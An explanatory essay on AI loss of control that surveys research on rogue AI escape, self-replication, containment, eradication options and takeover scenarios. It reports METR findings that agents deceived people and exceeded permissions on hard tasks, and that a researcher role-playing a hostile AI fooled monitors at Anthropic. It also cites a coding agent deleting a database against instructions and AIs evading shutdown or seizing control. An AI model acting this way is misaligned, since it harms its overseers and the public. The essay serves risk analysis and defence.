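Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, studied what researchers mean by losing control of AI. They searched 130 works for passages that explained in detail how an AI could bring about a particular outcome, and found 40 that fitted at least one of four recent definitions of loss of control. Only 12 described the outcome concretely enough to estimate its cost.

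Four of the 12 scenarios end in human extinction, two end in engineered pandemics, and two end in failures of critical infrastructure. The other four are a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation.

Stix and colleagues placed each scenario by its severity (how many people it affects and how badly) and its persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They used the estimated cost in dollars for both, converted to a scale from 0 to 100:

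score = 100 × log(cost) ÷ log($550 trillion)

A cost of $1 scores 0. Extinction, which they price at about $550 trillion, scores 100. They then divided the scale into three categories:

| Category | Cost | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation: limited harm that people can easily stop | Below $1.4 billion (a score of 62) | A coding agent deletes a company's database against instructions |
| Bounded loss of control: great damage that people can contain, perhaps at great cost | Between the other two | An AI locks administrators out of infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow down until people take the systems offline |
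| Strict loss of control: the greatest possible harm, which nobody can reverse | About $550 trillion (a score of 100) | Human extinction |

The lower boundary comes from a 2011 assessment in which the US government counted a cyberattack on data as a national event if it cost at least $1 billion. On cost alone, NotPetya would score 68, and the $3.5 trillion payments attack modelled for Lloyd's would score 85. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall in the bounded category and four in the strict one. Since none is a deviation, Stix and colleagues conclude that the AI mishaps of their time did not amount to loss of control.

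Society survives a bounded loss of control, so managed-threat doctrine could in principle work in that case. But the method uses the same cost estimate on both axes for each scenario, so all 12 lie on a diagonal line and the graph cannot show harm that is mild but very hard to stop. This flaw matters a great deal here because an endemic rogue AI population would cause that kind of harm for most of its existence. Stix and colleagues say that the two measures need not match, and they list such cases as a subject for future research.

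The $550 trillion value placed on extinction is also low. Spread over 8 billion people, it is about $69,000 a life, less than a hundredth of the $7.5 million that Mueller and Stewart use. At their figure, extinction would score 114 on a scale meant to stop at 100. This would raise the amount worth spending on prevention more than a hundredfold, though the difference looks small on the graph.

Stix and colleagues also left out the gradual loss of human influence because its outcome is so uncertain. Their strict category therefore omits futures in which people survive but never regain control, although those losses are also unrecoverable. They do not estimate how likely any scenario is. The counts of eight bounded scenarios and four strict ones reflect what researchers have described concretely, and the harm from extinction is unusually easy to quantify.

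### Keeping the danger suspended

Stix and colleagues expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which some AI system has enough ability and access to cause a disaster as soon as something goes wrong. They expect competition to push companies and armed forces to give their systems more access. The cause could be an AI with the wrong goals or an ordinary malfunction. Even if researchers learned to give AI the right goals, nobody could prove in advance that it would never malfunction.

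They therefore propose to hold this vulnerability in "perennial suspension", which means acting as though loss of control could happen at any time but has not happened yet. Developers would test systems before use, limit what the systems can do and monitor them, and governments would keep emergency plans that they could easily put into action.

The argument that disaster comes eventually assumes that the risk, like the gambler's, does not shrink quickly enough from one deployment to the next.

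Perennial suspension resembles managed-threat doctrine, but most of its measures are for systems that people still run. For example, an operator can reduce an agent's permissions, but a rogue AI population doesn't depend on permissions from an operator. The measures would prevent new escapes but do little about copies that had already escaped. Stix and colleagues add that people may not know why a disaster has not happened yet. A government could easily credit its safeguards for a year without a disaster when the AI had spent that year gathering resources.

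### Costly recovery and impossible recovery

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) starts after an AI has escaped control, when regaining control may be "extremely costly" or "impossible". Emergency plans are useful only if control can still be regained. People can only prepare beforehand for the impossible cases, with the aim of making it possible to regain control, even if doing so remains extremely difficult.

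Gruetzemacher suggests, for example, giving power stations physical shutdown controls that only people can operate, and building authorisation into the hardware of autonomous machines. These measures rely on physics and mathematics, so they might work even against an AI cleverer than their designers.

For AI systems that deliberately resist control, Gruetzemacher separates how capable they are from how deeply they have embedded themselves:

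| | Not yet deeply embedded | Deeply embedded |
|---|---|---|
| **Modest capability** | A nuisance that people can isolate | A swarm of agents on many devices, each unsophisticated, but together hard to remove |
| **High capability** | A recent escape, which people have a short time to stop | A powerful AI that prepares for countermeasures and may control money or physical assets |

Managed-threat doctrine might suit the swarm, which is hard to eliminate but has modest abilities. It does not suit the powerful AI listed below it in the table, and a swarm could become such an AI by switching to a much better model.

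The response has two stages. The first is containment, which cuts the AI off from what it needs to operate, such as data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. Gruetzemacher grades containment measures by how much disruption they cause. The mildest affect at most one data centre. Stronger measures shut down groups of data centres or parts of the network, and the most drastic cut electricity and production, which could disrupt supplies of food, water and medicine for billions of people.

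The second stage is to neutralise the threat before lifting the restrictions. Containment can work even if the AI survives, as long as it cannot act freely, but if it is still there when people switch everything back on, they face roughly the same threat as before. They could also keep some restrictions permanently or replace the affected equipment.

Containment lowers the harm ceiling, but only while it lasts. A dormant copy of the AI loses little by waiting, while keeping a network closed disrupts people's lives every day. Living with terrorism is different because most of the cost is police work and repairs, and ordinary life goes on.

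Gruetzemacher also hopes that good preparation would deter an AI from trying to seize control. This would work only if the AI cared about the consequences of failing. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that an AI that expected its developers to replace it soon might take large risks anyway.

### The price of eradication

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three last resorts for RAND. They are meant for an AI that has spread around the world and threatens an imminent catastrophe:

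- a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which damages electronics on the ground
- a shutdown of the global internet
- specialised AI tools that attack the rogue AI or compete with it.

Vermeer told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without thinking them through. His study found that all three options had mixed chances of success and risked serious collateral damage.

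A complete internet shutdown would be particularly difficult, and Gruetzemacher expects copies of the rogue AI would keep spreading after a partial one. An electromagnetic pulse might also miss some copies because, as Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window*, some data centres are shielded. An AI built to hunt the rogue one would probably need as much freedom as its target, so if it malfunctioned, there would be two rogue AIs. Vermeer's other AI tool would multiply until it used up the computing power the rogue AI needed, but he was unsure it could compete.

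The earlier comparison between elimination and tolerance assumed a campaign that was certain to succeed. If it succeeds only with probability s, the campaign's own risk r has to be smaller. With H as the total hazard of leaving the population alone, elimination is the safer choice when

r < s × H

In the earlier example with a constant hazard, a 30% chance of success raises the break-even point from 25 years to 83. If the hazard doubles every year, the break-even point moves only from the fifth year to the seventh. Unreliable weapons are therefore a good reason to tolerate a steady danger, but not one that is growing quickly.

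People can also reduce r in advance. Gruetzemacher recommends more secure supplies of food, medicine and electricity, partly because leaders will hesitate to order a shutdown that might kill large numbers of people. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that developers prepare rapid, flexible containment measures.

### What AI agents could do in early 2026

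In 2024 METR analysed rogue replication as a future threat. Barnett cites that analysis when describing AI systems that could obtain computing power, copy themselves to new servers and adapt to shutdown attempts. Less than two years after its analysis, METR was examining whether agents at the leading companies could take the first steps towards such replication.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and shared private information about how they used and monitored the models. METR asked whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

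METR found that AI agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that the agents could not have hidden a sizeable deployment from an active investigation by the company, or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

The evidence on means was mixed. When results were easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating what an opponent would do. As for motive, agents given hard tasks often deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish them. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios where an agent had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power.

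To test what opportunity a hostile AI would have, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing one, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. A real AI would have left similar notes, because the best models still had to reason in words to do anything difficult.

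This is good evidence that people could have removed an early rogue deployment from a company's own computers, where one owner can search every machine. It is much weaker evidence about a rogue AI population running outside the company, on machines with thousands of owners in many countries. The assessment period also ended in mid-March, before the summer's intrusions and the release of several stronger models. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026.

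The companies took part voluntarily, which also weakens the evidence. Any of them could have withdrawn without METR telling the public, and a company with something serious to hide would have had the most reason to do so. METR stands by its findings, but it let the companies remove private information and left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its conclusions.

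### Whether one hidden superintelligence is fatal

Many of the Washington players thought that a single hidden superintelligence would be enough to defeat humanity. The best argument for this view is that an AI takes far less computing power to run than to train. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or even 100,000 GPUs can run on a small cluster. Training also leaves many saved copies on many chips, and there is no way to prove to another government that every copy is gone. Such an AI could wait for years and would have to succeed only once.

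Several Anthropic researchers warned in September 2026 that rogue AI could destroy humanity. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported that nobody yet knows whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown that month, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. In November Amodei proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain, but this objection doesn't address whether the danger is real.

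People who think humanity could survive a hidden superintelligence argue that the superintelligence would still have to act through machines, laboratories and people. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a RAND proposal to protect infrastructure so well that even a superintelligence could not do serious harm through it. Such protection would also work against a criminal or a government using AI. But it would have to cover every route to an unrecoverable loss, and defences against outbreaks, for example, are far below that standard.

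An escaped AI might also stay well short of superintelligence. *Non technical strategies for confronting a human level AI* considers one that could design a more capable successor but decides not to. It could not be sure that the successor would share its goals, so it might try to survive as it is. People would then face a long contest with a roughly human-level opponent, which is closer to the problem governments have with terrorists. The contest would stay at that level only if nobody else built such a successor and lost control of it.

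### Whether weak copies can spread harmlessly

Barnett wants governments to keep the ability to halt AI development, but he accepts that some self-copying systems might "spread widely while remaining far from capable" of large-scale harm. Small models on neglected household devices, for example, would waste electricity and help with fraud, but society could probably tolerate them as it tolerates computer viruses.

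How many systems count as dangerous depends on the definition. Barnett counts a system as catastrophically dangerous if it could do catastrophic harm itself, if people could modify it to do so, or if it could substantially help develop a system that would. An agent that can't attack a power grid but is good at AI research would therefore count as dangerous. So might a weak agent that can replace its own model with a better one.

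The case for tolerating weak copies therefore rests on their staying weak, which is doubtful when they can switch models so easily.

### Whether friendly AI can hold the balance

Another answer is to use AI systems that serve people to keep the rogue ones in check. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) is named after a game theory proof about symmetrical games in which an extra move never hurts, such as noughts and crosses. In these games the second player cannot have a winning strategy. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy too, so both players would be certain to win, which is impossible.

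Christiano applies this to a contest for influence over the future. People with equally capable AI on their side could follow a plan similar to the rogue AI's, using their own resources. If they start with 99% of the world's resources, they should keep roughly 99% of the influence, and the rogue AI would remain a minor rival. By this argument, part of what went wrong in Washington was that the players had switched off every AI that might have been able to fight back.

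People would need AI systems they could trust with this job, and they would have to let those systems act quickly. A defending AI that waits for its users to understand and approve each step may lose to an opponent that does not. But if it acts without approval, people have already handed over much of the control they wanted to protect.

The contest may not be symmetrical either, as critics have shown with a small game between people and a rogue AI. Each side can take a gamble that gives it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of destroying both. People decide first, and the AI decides only if they pass. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning. People value victory at 3, life under the AI at 2 and destruction at 0, while the AI values its own victory at 3 and anything else at 0.

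The AI will gamble if it gets the chance, since 60% of 3 is 1.8 and half of 3 is only 1.5. People can therefore expect 1.2 from passing, 1.8 from gambling first and 2 from surrendering immediately. They have the same moves as the AI and go first, but they surrender because they care more about avoiding destruction. If life under the AI were worth nothing to them, they would gamble. In either case, the two sides do not reach a stable balance.

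Defence can also be harder than attack. If a rogue AI with 1% of the world's resources released a contagious disease, people could not protect themselves by copying its strategy and releasing another. They would need vaccines and clean air in time. Christiano's argument works best for slow competition over money and computing power, and worst for attacks that could cause an unrecoverable loss.

### Whether scarce hardware is enough

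Sceptics expect ordinary limits to contain the problem. Barnett notes that most AI chips, measured by performance, are in relatively few large data centres. Only a handful of factories make the best chips. A rogue AI population would become easier to find as it grew. Stopping all the crimes it might commit for money would be hard, but stopping it from spending the money on large amounts of computing looks considerably easier. METR's finding that agents could not hide a sizeable deployment supports this view.

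Barnett thinks this protection is getting weaker. The number of chips outside the main data centres is growing, and smuggled chips may leave no records. Estimates suggest that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a training run that needs 100,000 GPUs today would need about 1,200 in four years. Running a trained model takes far fewer GPUs than training it.

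The two sides may also mean different things by a population that survives a shutdown. One possible meaning is that the population replaces each copy that an owner switches off, and the replication experiments suggest that models are getting close to this on poorly defended machines. Another is that it survives a coordinated search by governments and cloud companies, which is much harder and which nobody has shown. Scarce hardware is a good reason to doubt that a large and capable population could survive such a search, but a weaker reason to doubt that a few dangerous copies could.

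### Where the positions divide

Each pair of positions depends on a different disputed assumption:

| Positions | What they disagree about |
|---|---|
| One hidden superintelligence is fatal / weak copies do little harm | Whether a population that starts weak will stay weak |
| One hidden superintelligence is fatal / friendly AI can hold the balance | Whether an attacker with few resources can cause a loss that defenders with many cannot prevent |
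| One hidden superintelligence is fatal / scarce hardware is enough | How much computing power an AI needs to cause an unrecoverable loss |
| Weak copies do little harm / friendly AI can hold the balance | Whether the threat justifies giving defending AI systems more freedom |
| Weak copies do little harm / scarce hardware is enough | Whether copies can spread on cheap devices or need powerful chips |
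| Friendly AI can hold the balance / scarce hardware is enough | Whether people with ordinary security tools can respond quickly enough |

Researchers can study some of these disagreements safely. They can measure which devices a model runs on, and repeat the measurement whenever a better model comes out. Exercises can show how long officials take to agree on a shutdown and carry it out, as long as the officials use real procedures and contact lists. The disagreement that matters most for the harm ceiling is whether a small attacker could defeat a much larger defender. This is harder to study, because researchers can test individual defences but cannot safely stage the whole contest.
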